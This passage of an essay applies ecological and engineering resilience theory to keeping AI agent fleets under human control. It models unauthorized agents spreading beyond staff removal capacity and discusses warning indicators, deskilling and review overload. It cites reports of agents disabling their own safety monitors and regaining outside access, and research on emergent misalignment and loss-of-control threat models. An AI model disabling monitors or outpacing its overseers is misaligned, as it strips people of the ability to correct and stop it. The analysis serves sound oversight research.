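Here N is the density of larvae, r is their growth rate and K is the highest density the foliage can support. β, which corresponds to M, is the most that birds can eat, and α is the density at which they eat half that amount. For some parameter values there is a low and a high stable density, with a threshold between them. Birds keep the budworm rare below the threshold, but above it they are already eating as much as they can, and an outbreak follows.

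As the forest grows, it can support more budworm, and the threshold moves closer to the low density. Budworm stay rare until the low state disappears and their numbers jump, which Ludwig and colleagues call a hard loss of stability. The numbers then collapse only if the foliage becomes much sparser than it was when the outbreak began.

Limits of this kind are a standard assumption in biology. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (Proverbio, Katz and Giordano, 2025) gives a rate that levels off as one of the usual ways to model how cells produce or break down proteins. But a limit on removal creates an edge only if whatever is being removed keeps growing fast enough to exceed that limit.

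The budworm model has one clear advantage over the model of oversight, which is that its population stays finite. In the model of oversight, a burst of 101 agents grows for ever, and Ludwig and colleagues reject one of their own examples as unbelievable because it too can grow without limit. A laboratory has a limited number of agents. If it has 1,000, and spread slows as fewer are left to draw in, growth becomes ax(1 − x/1,000). The edge then moves from 100 to 113, and a burst beyond it settles at 887 unauthorized agents, where staff remove 100 an hour and 100 more go astray. This is a second regime of the kind that ecological resilience requires. To get out of it, staff would have to remove more than 250 agents an hour until the number was well below 500, although 100 an hour had been enough to keep control before the burst.

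With fewer than 400 agents, the same laboratory would have no edge. Agents could never go astray faster than 100 an hour, so staff would recover from any burst, even one that included every agent. Whether an edge exists can therefore depend on how many agents can affect one another.

Ludwig and colleagues illustrate the same point with a raft. A single raft with a heavy load on top can flip over if its passengers all move at once. A raft made of loosely connected parts may lose one part and keep the rest, unless the connections become stiff. If the laboratory divided its 1,000 agents into ten groups of 100 and activity couldn't pass between groups, each group could add at most 25 unauthorized agents an hour. Staff could then recover, without added capacity, from a burst that took in all 300 agents in three groups. The protection disappears if a shared account or message board connects the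 groups.

### Aircraft, a reactor and the limits of their controls

The same limit applies to machines that are unstable without constant correction. In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, Stein (1989) warned that many of the most dangerous systems are of this kind. The published version, Stein (2003), includes a short argument that an unstable system with limited controls can be stable only within some distance of its usual state, because a large enough deviation grows faster than the controls can reduce it. In the oversight model, this happens to any deviation above M/a.

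Stein simulated the controls of the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that was too unstable for a pilot to fly for long without automatic help. The simulated aircraft responded normally to small commands. Larger ones drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed, and slightly larger commands than those made the aircraft diverge. The JAS-39, a Swedish fighter, crashed on landing in 1989 during an early test flight, after oscillations in which its controls reached their limits. Engineers redesigned the control software, but a JAS-39 with the new version had an accident in 1993 for similar reasons.

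Chernobyl is Stein's most serious example of steady control with little margin. In 1986 the operators of its fourth reactor were holding it at 200 megawatts of heat, well below the permitted minimum of 700. At such low power the design was unstable, because more steam strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. The automatic controls still held the power steady, so anyone who watched only the power would have thought the reactor was under control. Then steam began to build up during a test. The controls inserted all the rods available to them at full speed, but this was too little and too slow. Stein estimated that power was doubling in less than half a second. He cautioned that this account was his own, very simplified interpretation of the accident.

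Speed was still essential in these systems. As a rule of thumb, Stein wanted controls that could respond accurately at least ten times as fast as an unstable aircraft diverges. The X-29 managed less than seven times and flew only because it received an exemption from the usual specifications. But more aggressive control can also do harm. Stein suggested that designers could reduce the problems caused by limits on control speed if they assumed slower controls from the start, though correction would then be poorer. An aircraft can thus give up some engineering resilience to gain ecological resilience. The oversight model leaves out this trade-off because, in that model, raising k has no downside.

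Another remedy is to keep the controls from reaching their limits. *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Unstable Plants with Saturating Actuators* (Kapasouris, Athans and Stein, 1988) does this by filtering the commands that enter such a system. A laboratory could do something similar by limiting how many agents its researchers can start at once. That would reduce the shocks the laboratory causes itself, but not those from outside.

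### What the model leaves out

The most important assumption is that unauthorized activity spreads. If a is zero, there is no edge, and five fast responders would clear even 1,000 agents in about ten hours. An agent that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong files may not affect any other agent, and the warning about fast recovery close to the edge doesn't apply to incidents like that. Spread is more plausible when agents share messages, files or passwords. The example uses a value of 1 per hour to make the arithmetic easy, so that value may not be typical.

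The agents' actions probably also affect the staff's capacity. Digital Journal's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports cases in which agents interfered with the monitoring of their behavior. If each unauthorized agent reduced the staff's capacity by half an agent per hour, the edge would fall from 100 to 67. Agents that switched off a monitor could also lengthen the delay.

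Routine incidents use up capacity too. If they add 30 unauthorized agents an hour, the edge falls to 70, but the return rate after a small burst is still 19 per hour. Capacity can also decline over months as people leave or lose practice, though the model keeps it fixed.

The model counts every agent equally, although an agent with an administrator's password may matter more than fifty agents without one. It also ignores chance. In a burst of 95, about 95 agents go astray in the first hour and staff stop 100, and random variation in those numbers could easily exceed the difference of five. A laboratory might recover from one burst of 95 and lose control in the next. In practice, the edge would be a range of burst sizes over which recovery gradually becomes less likely.

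## Whether recovery speed gives warning of a nearby edge

In the model with a hard limit on removal, the speed of recovery from small incidents gave no information about the edge. But in many natural systems, recovery slows as the basin shrinks, so engineering and ecological resilience fall together. An observer can then time recoveries from small shocks and learn that the edge has moved closer without going near it, which is the best argument for relying on recovery speed.

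### Critical slowing down

Critical slowing down is the lengthening of recovery that some systems show as they approach a tipping point. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explain it with a short equation. With the usual state at zero and the edge at w, the equation is

dx/dt = −cx(w − x)

where x is the deviation and c is a positive constant. The pull back towards the usual state is zero at x = 0, where the system is at rest, and zero again at the edge. For a small deviation, x is negligible beside w, so the equation is approximately dx/dt = −cwx. The deviation then shrinks exponentially, and the return rate is cw. If w falls from 10 to 1 while c stays the same, recovery becomes ten times slower. When w reaches zero, the edge meets the usual state and small deviations stop shrinking.

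The return rate depends on c as well as w, so nobody can calculate the basin's width from it without knowing c. If c doubles while w halves, the basin shrinks but the return rate stays the same.

*Technical Explanation of Slowing Down of Recovery Rates* (van Nes and Scheffer, 2007) describes two common ways for a model to cross such a threshold. In a fold bifurcation, the stable state and the edge meet and disappear. In a transcritical bifurcation, as in the equation above, they meet and exchange roles. Recovery slows before both, and according to Scheffer and colleagues, the slowing typically starts far from the threshold. In more realistic models, the return rate still falls steadily as the basin shrinks, often almost in proportion.

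Slow recovery also changes a system's ordinary fluctuations, so observers can detect it even when they cannot stage a disturbance. If a system is still recovering from one small shock when the next arrives, successive measurements become more strongly correlated, and the fluctuations grow because the effects of the shocks accumulate. With equal random shocks at regular intervals Δt and a return rate r, the correlation is ρ = e^(−rΔt) and the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²). For example, if a laboratory measures a deviation every five minutes and its half-life lengthens from ten minutes to twenty, the correlation rises from 0.71 to 0.84 and the variance rises by 71 percent. Scheffer and colleagues show the same pattern in a model of a harvested population. Close to collapse, the correlation was 0.90 instead of 0.76, and the standard deviation was nearly six times as large.

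These traces would be hard to use at Tarn, the invented laboratory, because its count of unauthorized agents is usually zero or one, which leaves almost no fluctuations to analyse. Tarn would have to time its recoveries directly instead.

### Evidence from living systems

Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, tested the prediction that recovery slows near a tipping point, using a small living system in the laboratory. They noted that evidence of this slowing in living systems had been lacking, and they found that the system did recover more slowly as it neared its tipping point.

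A field experiment on seagrass in Mauritania is closer to the problem of oversight because it varied both the size of the disturbance and the stress on the system. The researchers cleared patches of one and nine square metres at different heights on the shore. Seagrass higher up spends longer out of the water and dries out more. *Evidence for ‘critical slowing down’ in seagrass* reports that recovery was six times slower in the high zone than in the low one. Large patches in the low zone recovered faster than small patches in the high zone, so anyone who compared recovery times without recording the stress could have concluded that seagrass recovers faster from larger disturbances. However, the zones also differed in other ways, and the density of the microbial film on the mud and sediment build-up best explained the recovery rates. The experiment shows recovery slowing under stress, but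 it didn't measure how much seagrass each zone could lose before the meadow collapsed.

Existing records can sometimes replace an experiment. *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation* used aerial photographs of two Dutch marshes to measure how long plants took to grow back after erosion. The marshes changed from dense vegetation to nearly bare mudflat where the tide covered the ground about 47 percent of the time at one site and 43 percent at the other. The researchers could therefore compare recovery times with the position of an observed threshold, but an oversight team has no record of past collapses to use in this way.

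### Yeast under different kinds of stress

Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015), in *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, measured both the return rate and the width of the basin in laboratory yeast. Yeast breaks down sucrose outside its cells, so neighbours share the product. A dense population can feed itself this way, but a sparse one dies out, and the edge is the density that separates the two outcomes.

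Each day the researchers diluted the yeast and moved it into fresh liquid. In one experiment they increased the dilution by 10 percent a day, which acts like a rising death rate. In another they cut the sucrose by 20 percent a day. The populations in both experiments collapsed within a few weeks. Among 20 replicate populations, the variation in density relative to the mean rose clearly before each collapse. The correlation in density from one day to the next also rose, but the trend was not statistically significant in either experiment.

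Dai and colleagues then kept populations under fixed conditions to compare the two measures directly. They measured width as the difference between the usual density and the lowest density from which a population could recover. They estimated the return rate from daily growth near the usual density.

Return speed and basin width both fell as any one stress increased, whether dilution, lack of sucrose or added salt. For the same loss of width, return speed dropped most under dilution, less under salt and least under lack of sucrose. The same return rate could therefore indicate danger under one stress and relative safety under another. Among the measured conditions, some populations recovered faster than others despite having narrower basins.

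To see whether a population could gain speed while losing width, Dai and colleagues simulated two changes at once. They lowered the dilution factor from 1,000 to 600, which helps yeast, and cut the greatest density the liquid could support by 70 percent, which harms it. Solving their model with the published settings gives these figures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Return rate per day | 0.45 | 0.82 |
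| Usual density, cells per microlitre | 92,000 | 35,300 |
| Largest loss from which the population recovers, cells per microlitre | 79,500 | 33,900 |
| The same loss as a share of the population | 86% | 96% |

The return rate nearly doubles while the number of cells the population can lose falls by more than half. Dai and colleagues compare this to wild animals whose habitat keeps breaking up while people kill fewer of them. But the last row shows that the population can survive losing a larger share of its cells after the changes, so it is safer against anything that kills a fixed percentage. Dai and colleagues note that a ratio may be the better measure of width for such shocks, and in their simulation, whether return rate and width diverge at all depends on which measure of width is used. Oversight has the same ambiguity, since 40 unauthorized agents are 4 percent of a fleet of 1,000 and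 20 percent of a fleet of 200.

According to the paper's supplement, the two measures must agree very close to a fold bifurcation, where the return rate is proportional to the width of the basin. Farther away, the mathematics doesn't guarantee that they change together, so experiments have to determine whether they do in each system. In a simple equation from the supplement, the return rate is 2β and the width is 2β/(3α), so raising α narrows the basin without changing the return rate. The paper reports no single stress that had this effect on its yeast.

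### A gradual limit on removal

The hard-limit model allowed no warning because each responder worked at full speed until everyone was busy. In many teams the work slows earlier. Responders may share a queue, a set of tools or one supervisor, so every additional agent delays work on the others. A second removal rule describes such a team:

dx/dt = ax − Mx/(h + x)

As before, x is the number of unauthorized agents, a is the rate at which each draws in others, and M is the most that staff can remove per hour. The new quantity, h, is the number of agents at which staff remove M/2 per hour.

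When x is small beside h, staff remove about (M/h)x agents an hour, so the return rate is M/h − a. At the edge, removal only just matches spread, which means a = M/(h + x). The edge is therefore at

x = M/a − h = (h/a)(M/h − a)

The edge equals the return rate multiplied by h/a. As long as h and a stay the same, timing small incidents reveals any change in the edge. With a = 1 and h = 5, halving M from 100 to 50 cuts the return rate from 19 to 9 per hour and the edge from 95 agents to 45. The half-life of a small burst rises from 2.2 to 4.6 minutes. Under the hard limit, the same halving moved the edge from 100 agents to 50 but left the half-life at 2.2 minutes.

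But h and a can also change, and then the return rate is a poor guide even under the gradual rule. The examples below are invented.

| Situation | M | h | a | Return rate per hour | Half-life | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 5 | 1 | 19 | 2.2 minutes | 95 |
| Half the capacity | 50 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 4.6 minutes | 45 |
| Activity spreads twice as fast | 100 | 5 | 2 | 18 | 2.3 minutes | 45 |
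| A second person must confirm each stop | 100 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 4.6 minutes | 90 |
| Half the capacity, but better tools | 50 | 2 | 1 | 24 | 1.7 minutes | 48 |

Faster spread brings the edge as close as losing half the capacity does but, as under the hard limit, it hardly changes the half-life. The rule about a second person doubles the time that small incidents take, assuming that staff can confirm many stops in parallel, but hardly moves the edge. A manager who treated slower recovery as a warning would raise the alarm over the new rule and overlook the faster spread. In the last row, recovery speeds up while the edge moves closer, as in the yeast simulation.

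### Testing whether a busy team is slower

An oversight team can tell which removal rule fits it better by checking whether small incidents already take longer when the team is busy. The figures below compare the gradual rule (M = 100, h = 5) with a hard limit set by five responders who each stop 20 agents an hour.

| Unauthorized agents active at once | Average time to stop each one, gradual limit | Average time, hard limit |
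|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 3 | 4.8 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |

If recovery times rise steadily with workload, the speed of small recoveries gives some information about response capacity, and a slowdown deserves attention. If they stay flat until every responder is occupied, recovery from ordinary incidents will look equally fast until capacity runs out, however much the team has already lost. Even a steady rise doesn't show how fast unauthorized activity spreads, which the team has to measure separately.

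For this test, staff need to record how many agents each incident involved at the start, how much other work the responders had open, and the return time, measured from alert to stop. Plotting return time against the starting number of agents shows where staff begin to fall behind, and plotting it against workload distinguishes the two rules. Plotting it over time can show deterioration, but only among incidents of similar size that occurred under a similar workload. Otherwise a run of small incidents could hide a slowdown, as the seagrass results suggest.

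Whatever causes a busy period may also make each incident harder. Staging incidents at random times avoids this problem. It also provides more cases, and having too few is likely to be the main obstacle.

### How many incidents a comparison needs

Recovery times vary a great deal, so a few slow incidents prove little. Suppose that staff have the same chance of stopping an incident in every minute, which makes the durations follow an exponential distribution. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change at the usual 5 percent significance level, a laboratory needs about

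n = 15.7 / (ln R)²

comparable incidents before the change and the same number after it, where R is the ratio of the two mean times.

| Change in mean recovery time | Incidents needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Twice as long | 33 |
| 50% longer | 96 |
| 25% longer | 316 |
| 5.6% longer | About 5,400 |

The last row shows the effect of doubling the rate of spread, which cuts the return rate from 19 to 18. At 50 detected incidents a year, Tarn would need about 16 months to confirm that recovery times had doubled, and more than 200 years to confirm the effect of faster spread. Conditions would almost certainly change before even the 16 months were over, as they would during a long series of drills.

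Tarn can test the effect of workload by comparing busy periods with quiet ones, so it doesn't need data from before and after a change. To distinguish an average duration of 3.6 minutes from one of 6, it would need 61 incidents in quiet periods and 61 in busy ones, and it could stage some of these incidents. It will need fewer if the durations vary less than the exponential distribution implies. If a few incidents run for days, it will need many more, or a measure less sensitive to them, such as the median.

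Ecologists have trouble detecting warning signs even with far more data. *No warning for slow transitions* simulated systems approaching a tipping point, with 2,500 measurements in each series. The slower a system responded to changing conditions, the more often the warning signs failed to show a significant rise. Heßler and Kamps (2022), in *Quantifying resilience and the risk of regime shifts under strong correlated noise*, note that real records are often short and coarse, and that strong, correlated noise distorts the statistics. The signs are also of limited use on field data, as O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) report in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. Lakes are among the systems for which ecologists have the best evidence of alternative regimes, so the signs are unlikely to work better on incident logs.

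### False alarms and missed warnings

More data would not remove every error, because recovery can slow when no edge is near, such as before a smooth and reversible change. Kefi and colleagues (2013) found that ecologists still lacked indicators specific to catastrophic shifts, but they argue that slower recovery is useful as a general sign that stability may be declining. A slowdown therefore gives an oversight team reason to look for its cause, but it doesn't show that control is about to collapse.

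A trend in the disturbances can also cause false alarms. If agents take on more complicated work, each incident may take longer to resolve even though staff could handle as many as before.

Missed warnings are the more serious problem. Critical slowing down appears when conditions change gradually and bring the edge closer to the system's usual state. A large shock can push a system over an edge that hasn't moved, without recovery slowing beforehand. Scheffer and colleagues list such rare events among the causes of missed warnings, along with sudden and permanent changes in external conditions. A laboratory makes a sudden change of this kind when it replaces its AI model overnight. If the new model's agents pass on workarounds much faster, the edge moves at once, but every recovery time in the log was measured with the old model.

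Dai and colleagues cite two studies that state the limits more strongly. Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham argued in 2010 that regime shifts in ecosystems can occur with no warning, and Carl Boettiger and Hastings found no early warning signals for shifts caused by chance fluctuations. In an oversight team, such a shift could occur when several moderate incidents happen to arrive on the same night and together exceed what the staff can clear.

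A false alarm is less harmful than false reassurance. If a slowdown is a false alarm, staff lose some time looking for its cause. If managers treat steady recovery times as proof of a wide margin, they may approve more agents or a smaller team when the edge is already close. A slowdown is therefore worth investigating, but steady recovery times justify very little unless the team has shown that workload affects recovery time.

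### Moving an AI model and moving it back

One AI experiment measured something like both quantities. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a language model to misbehave broadly after training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied it in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained the model further on 6,000 examples, varying the share that was bad, and checked its answers to 44 questions for malicious or illegal suggestions.

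Mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the training examples (1,500) gave subtly wrong health advice, or when 75 percent (4,500) contained insecure code. To measure recovery, Wang and colleagues took a model they had trained entirely on insecure code and retrained it on secure code. The retraining lasted 35 steps of four examples each, or 140 examples in total, although the paper elsewhere gives 120 and 200. Afterward, only 0.1 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Retraining on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 percent misaligned.

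It took thousands of examples to misalign the model and fewer than 200 to restore it. The first figure doesn't locate an edge, the point beyond which developers could no longer bring the model back, because the retraining worked. The two figures therefore don't establish high resilience in both senses. Models trained entirely on bad advice were more misaligned than the one trained on insecure code, so they might have been harder to restore. The shares of 25 and 75 percent show how hard the model was to change, which Walker and colleagues call resistance. They aren't safe limits, since Wang and colleagues note that other researchers have altered models' behaviour with much smaller shares of poisoned data.

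The 0.1 percent figure overstates the recovery. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model restored with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one restored with secure code. Wang and colleagues claim that repair is easy only for this type of misalignment. The repair also required developers who knew that something was wrong, had correct examples and could still retrain the model. They couldn't have repaired a copy running on someone else's computers this way, even if the repair needed very few examples.

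The warning sign in the experiment was a change in the model's internal activity, rather than slower recovery. A pattern that the researchers linked to a "toxic persona" rose substantially when only 5 percent of the examples were bad, while the model's answers still showed no misalignment. The researchers found this pattern by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, so it is uncertain whether the method would reveal an unfamiliar problem in time.

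Changing the same internal patterns directly can also misalign a model, without thousands of bad examples. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models. They made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time by strengthening a single pattern, and brought the rate in misaligned models back close to normal by adjusting individual patterns. A model that tolerates a lot of bad training data can therefore still become misaligned after one targeted internal change.

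## Slow changes that narrow the margin while recovery stays fast

In the oversight model, the edge is response capacity divided by the rate at which unauthorized activity spreads. A slow variable can bring the edge closer by reducing capacity or speeding the spread. Staff may not notice, because everyday incidents are too small to need the lost capacity. Successful control can even start this process, as ecologists found in managing forests, rivers and fisheries.

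### Putting out every small fire

*Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996) describes how agencies weaken the systems they control. An agency holds a fluctuating system steady, and at first this works. But as the system's natural range of variation shrinks, it becomes less resilient to outside shocks. Encouraged by early success, the agency drops research and monitoring and concentrates on making its control more efficient. Society invests on the assumption that control will last, comes to depend on it and demands more of it.

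In forests, for example, putting out a small fire leaves fuel on the ground that the fire would have burned, so a later fire is harder to stop. In the Blue Mountains of Oregon and Washington, Douglas-fir and true fir became more abundant under fire suppression. According to *Effects of Fire Suppression on Ecosystems and Diversity*, drought, insects and disease kill trees in such overcrowded forests, and the dead trees feed larger and more severe fires.

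Suppression also has an immediate effect that doesn't depend on fuel build-up. Crews can put out mild fires but not extreme ones, so the fires that remain are mostly extreme. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, call this the suppression bias. Because almost no landscape exists where people let every fire burn, they simulated thousands of fires that differed only in how hard crews fought them. The largest 1 percent of fires accounted for 4 percent of the burned area with no suppression and 91 percent with maximum suppression. Maximum suppression also raised average severity as much as 102 years of fuel build-up would have. Suppression still reduced the total area burned.

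The fuel effect applies only partly to AI. A forest grows new fuel whatever fire crews do, but staff who stop an agent can also remove the cause of the incident, by closing a network gap or replacing a stolen key. Those fixes leave the laboratory safer after each incident. The comparison holds better when staff stop the agents but leave the cause in place. This may have happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents regained outside access soon after a restart.

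The suppression bias carries over more easily because it needs no build-up. If automatic controls end every simple incident, staff will see only the incidents the controls couldn't handle, and they will have had little practice. Foresters set fires on purpose to reduce fuel, and the simulated crews leave those fires alone. Staged incidents could similarly give staff practice.

The theory has limits even in ecology. In *The Pathology of Command and Control*, Cox (2016) notes that managing for a single goal sometimes protects the rest of a system, as when saving one species requires saving its habitat. Cox adds that Holling and Meffe accepted that control has benefits, and that handing it to local users or private firms doesn't reliably prevent the same mistakes. The fire example is not a reason for a laboratory to tolerate small incidents.

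### Human skill

People who rely on AI for a task may become worse at doing it without AI. This is a danger for oversight when staff use AI tools to investigate and stop agents, because the tools may fail in the same event as the agents. Recovery times would stay short as long as the tools worked, even if staff were losing the ability to respond without them.

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared examinations that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations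 to 22.4 percent of 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A drop of that size within three months would be alarming if AI caused it, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods. The centres also performed many more examinations after they introduced AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The study didn't test whether the doctors' detection rate would recover if they stopped using AI.

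Experiments on software developers avoid some of these problems. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the code and their ability to read and debug it, without making them significantly faster on average. These experiments concern skills that people never acquire, which also matter for oversight as new staff replace those who learned without AI.

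There is also evidence that AI helps people learn. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) cites a study of 5,172 customer-support workers, in which those with two months' experience and an AI assistant did about as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. But the newer workers were using the assistant at the time, so this comparison doesn't show what they could do alone.

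A good indicator is therefore how well people perform without help. Liu and colleagues suggest periodic unaided tasks to reveal whether AI is speeding up learning or hiding a loss of skill. Every few months, a laboratory could time its staff as they stop a staged incident without AI tools. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar test of understanding, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research. If those people didn't understand a quarter of such projects, 17 random audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If they didn't understand 5 percent, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. No laboratory has yet tried these audits.

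### Review load

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague can examine before it takes effect. This review gives people a chance to notice something an agent shouldn't have done, but AI can write changes much faster than people can read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double output with AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

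| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, so the shares understate how much more went unread. The number with no human review rose roughly ninefold, while the number with a human comment grew by about two thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. Careful reading thus grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and much more slowly than the amount to read.

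Code quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reversals should have increased if the lost reviews had been catching many serious faults, so this is real evidence against the worry. Automated review may now catch much of what people used to. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower harm, because their measures miss many defects and barely capture how easy the code will be to maintain. The measures also come from ordinary work, so they can't show how the company would cope if its AI wrote hundreds of harmful changes at once and the AI reviewers missed them all.

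Evidence from open-source projects is less clear. Bodkin and colleagues studied projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human comments per line of code had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level for pull requests with detected AI use and to 46 percent for the rest. The share of pull requests without detected AI use that received a review stayed near 80 percent. Undetected AI use may explain part of the fall in comments on these pull requests, or reviewers may have had more code to read. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review.

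When people do review AI-written code, they seem to review it carefully. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes received about 9 percent more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20 percent longer to pass review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8 percent more rounds, though He and colleagues found no such increase. The problem is therefore the amount of code more than careless review.

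A team that starts with plenty of spare capacity can go a long time without noticing that its load is growing. Suppose a team receives 25 cases a day and can handle 100. If cases and capacity grew by the same factors as pull requests and reviewers did at this company, the team would receive 78 and could handle 150, so its spare capacity would fall only from 75 to 72. After a second period of the same growth, it would receive 240 cases and could handle only 225.

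The indicator should therefore compare load with capacity and follow both over time. He and his colleagues also advise companies to track which code humans no longer review, since an average could hide a critical system whose code nobody reads.

### Dependence on AI for essential work

Anthropic (2026) said in *When AI Builds Itself* that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Bodkin and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google also put the AI-written share of their new code at 75 percent or more. Anthropic also says Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve a result without understanding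 it.

These figures come from the companies themselves, and they measure use more than dependence. If AI wrote 80 percent of the code at two companies, the one whose engineers could go back to writing code by hand within a week would depend on AI much less than the one whose engineers no longer knew their own systems.

Control can count as lost when regaining it would be extremely disruptive. Growing dependence on AI agents therefore shrinks the basin by making shutdown more disruptive, even if the agents behave exactly as before. A laboratory that could switch off all its agents for a week in 2024 might find in 2026 that this would also halt its security team. Its everyday recovery times would not change, because stopping one agent would still cause almost no disruption.

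Dependence can also change how people respond to warnings. Cox quotes Holling and Meffe's remark that "with dependency comes denial", along with pressure for still more control. In an AI company, managers might respond to each incident by adding another layer of AI monitoring when the underlying problem is that they have become too dependent on AI to stop. But companies can evidently still make some large stops. In September 2026, Mediafax reported that OpenAI had suspended training of its most advanced models.

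The most direct indicator is how long essential work can continue with AI switched off. A laboratory could switch off AI in one department at a time, first for a day and then for a week, and record which tasks stopped and what losses the interruption caused.

### Faster and more numerous agents

More agents produce more alerts, which use up response capacity. If the agents share accounts or messages, adding more may also raise the rate of spread. A higher rate brings the edge closer but hardly slows recovery from small bursts.

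There is little direct evidence on how many agents companies run, but spending gives a rough idea. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Spending isn't a count of agents, since longer tasks also cost more, but the company was clearly using far more AI for each change that people could review. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who described a coming stage of adoption in which hundreds to thousands of agents run and people "monitor by exception". Cherny placed Anthropic one step before that stage and moving towards it.

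Bodkin and colleagues also looked at 42 accounts that each had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024. That share later fell below 30 percent, or to about 40 percent in projects that stayed active throughout. The accounts use some form of automation, though not necessarily AI. Their review rate suggests that human attention falls most where one operator produces the most.

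Two indicators would help. The number of agents per responder is easy to count. The rate of spread is harder to measure, but a laboratory can estimate it by releasing a harmless instruction among its agents on an isolated network and counting how many have passed it on after an hour. The laboratory would have to repeat this test for every new AI model.

### A narrowing margin for society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that society as a whole could lose its margin without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, that need shrinks, and people lose a source of influence that does not come from law. The losses can reinforce one another. Companies that earn money without workers can use it to influence politics, and people with less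 political power find it harder to protect their incomes.

Stix and colleagues describe a different danger, a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could obtain them on their own, but nothing has yet triggered one. Misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could do so. Economic and strategic pressure to use AI in important work makes this state likely unless governments and companies manage it well. Society would then have to keep the danger in "perennial suspension" through limits on AI systems, monitoring and emergency plans.

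In the valley analogy, Stix and colleagues describe a ball that lies close to the ridge until something kicks it, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a valley that gradually flattens, so that the ball may leave without a kick. Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment from their study because it is so uncertain.

Both accounts are theoretical. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, but they consider it highly likely that society would eventually face a threat of this kind. The cumulative risk depends heavily on whether the yearly risk falls. A constant risk of 1 percent a year compounds to 63 percent over a century. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total never reaches 2 percent. Society could therefore remain vulnerable for a long time without losing control, provided that safeguards keep improving.

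Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on whether people can keep their influence once their work is no longer needed. Pensioners and children are politically protected in many countries even though the economy doesn't need their work. But they live among voters and relatives whose work is needed, so their position doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed.

### The case that control is keeping up

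In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread through society at the pace of earlier technologies such as electricity. New capabilities may arrive quickly, but organisations take years to change their work around them, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That leaves time for rules, training and safeguards to develop. They expect people's work to consist increasingly of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, and they recommend policies that build resilience. In their view, the slow changes include growth in human control.

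Results from He and colleagues support part of this. Even at a company with unlimited AI budgets and strong pressure from its leaders, output took ten months to nearly double. The gain was small and not statistically significant in code the company had started before 2022. But AI-written pull requests rose from almost none to about 90 percent during the 28-month study, which is fast for any technology.

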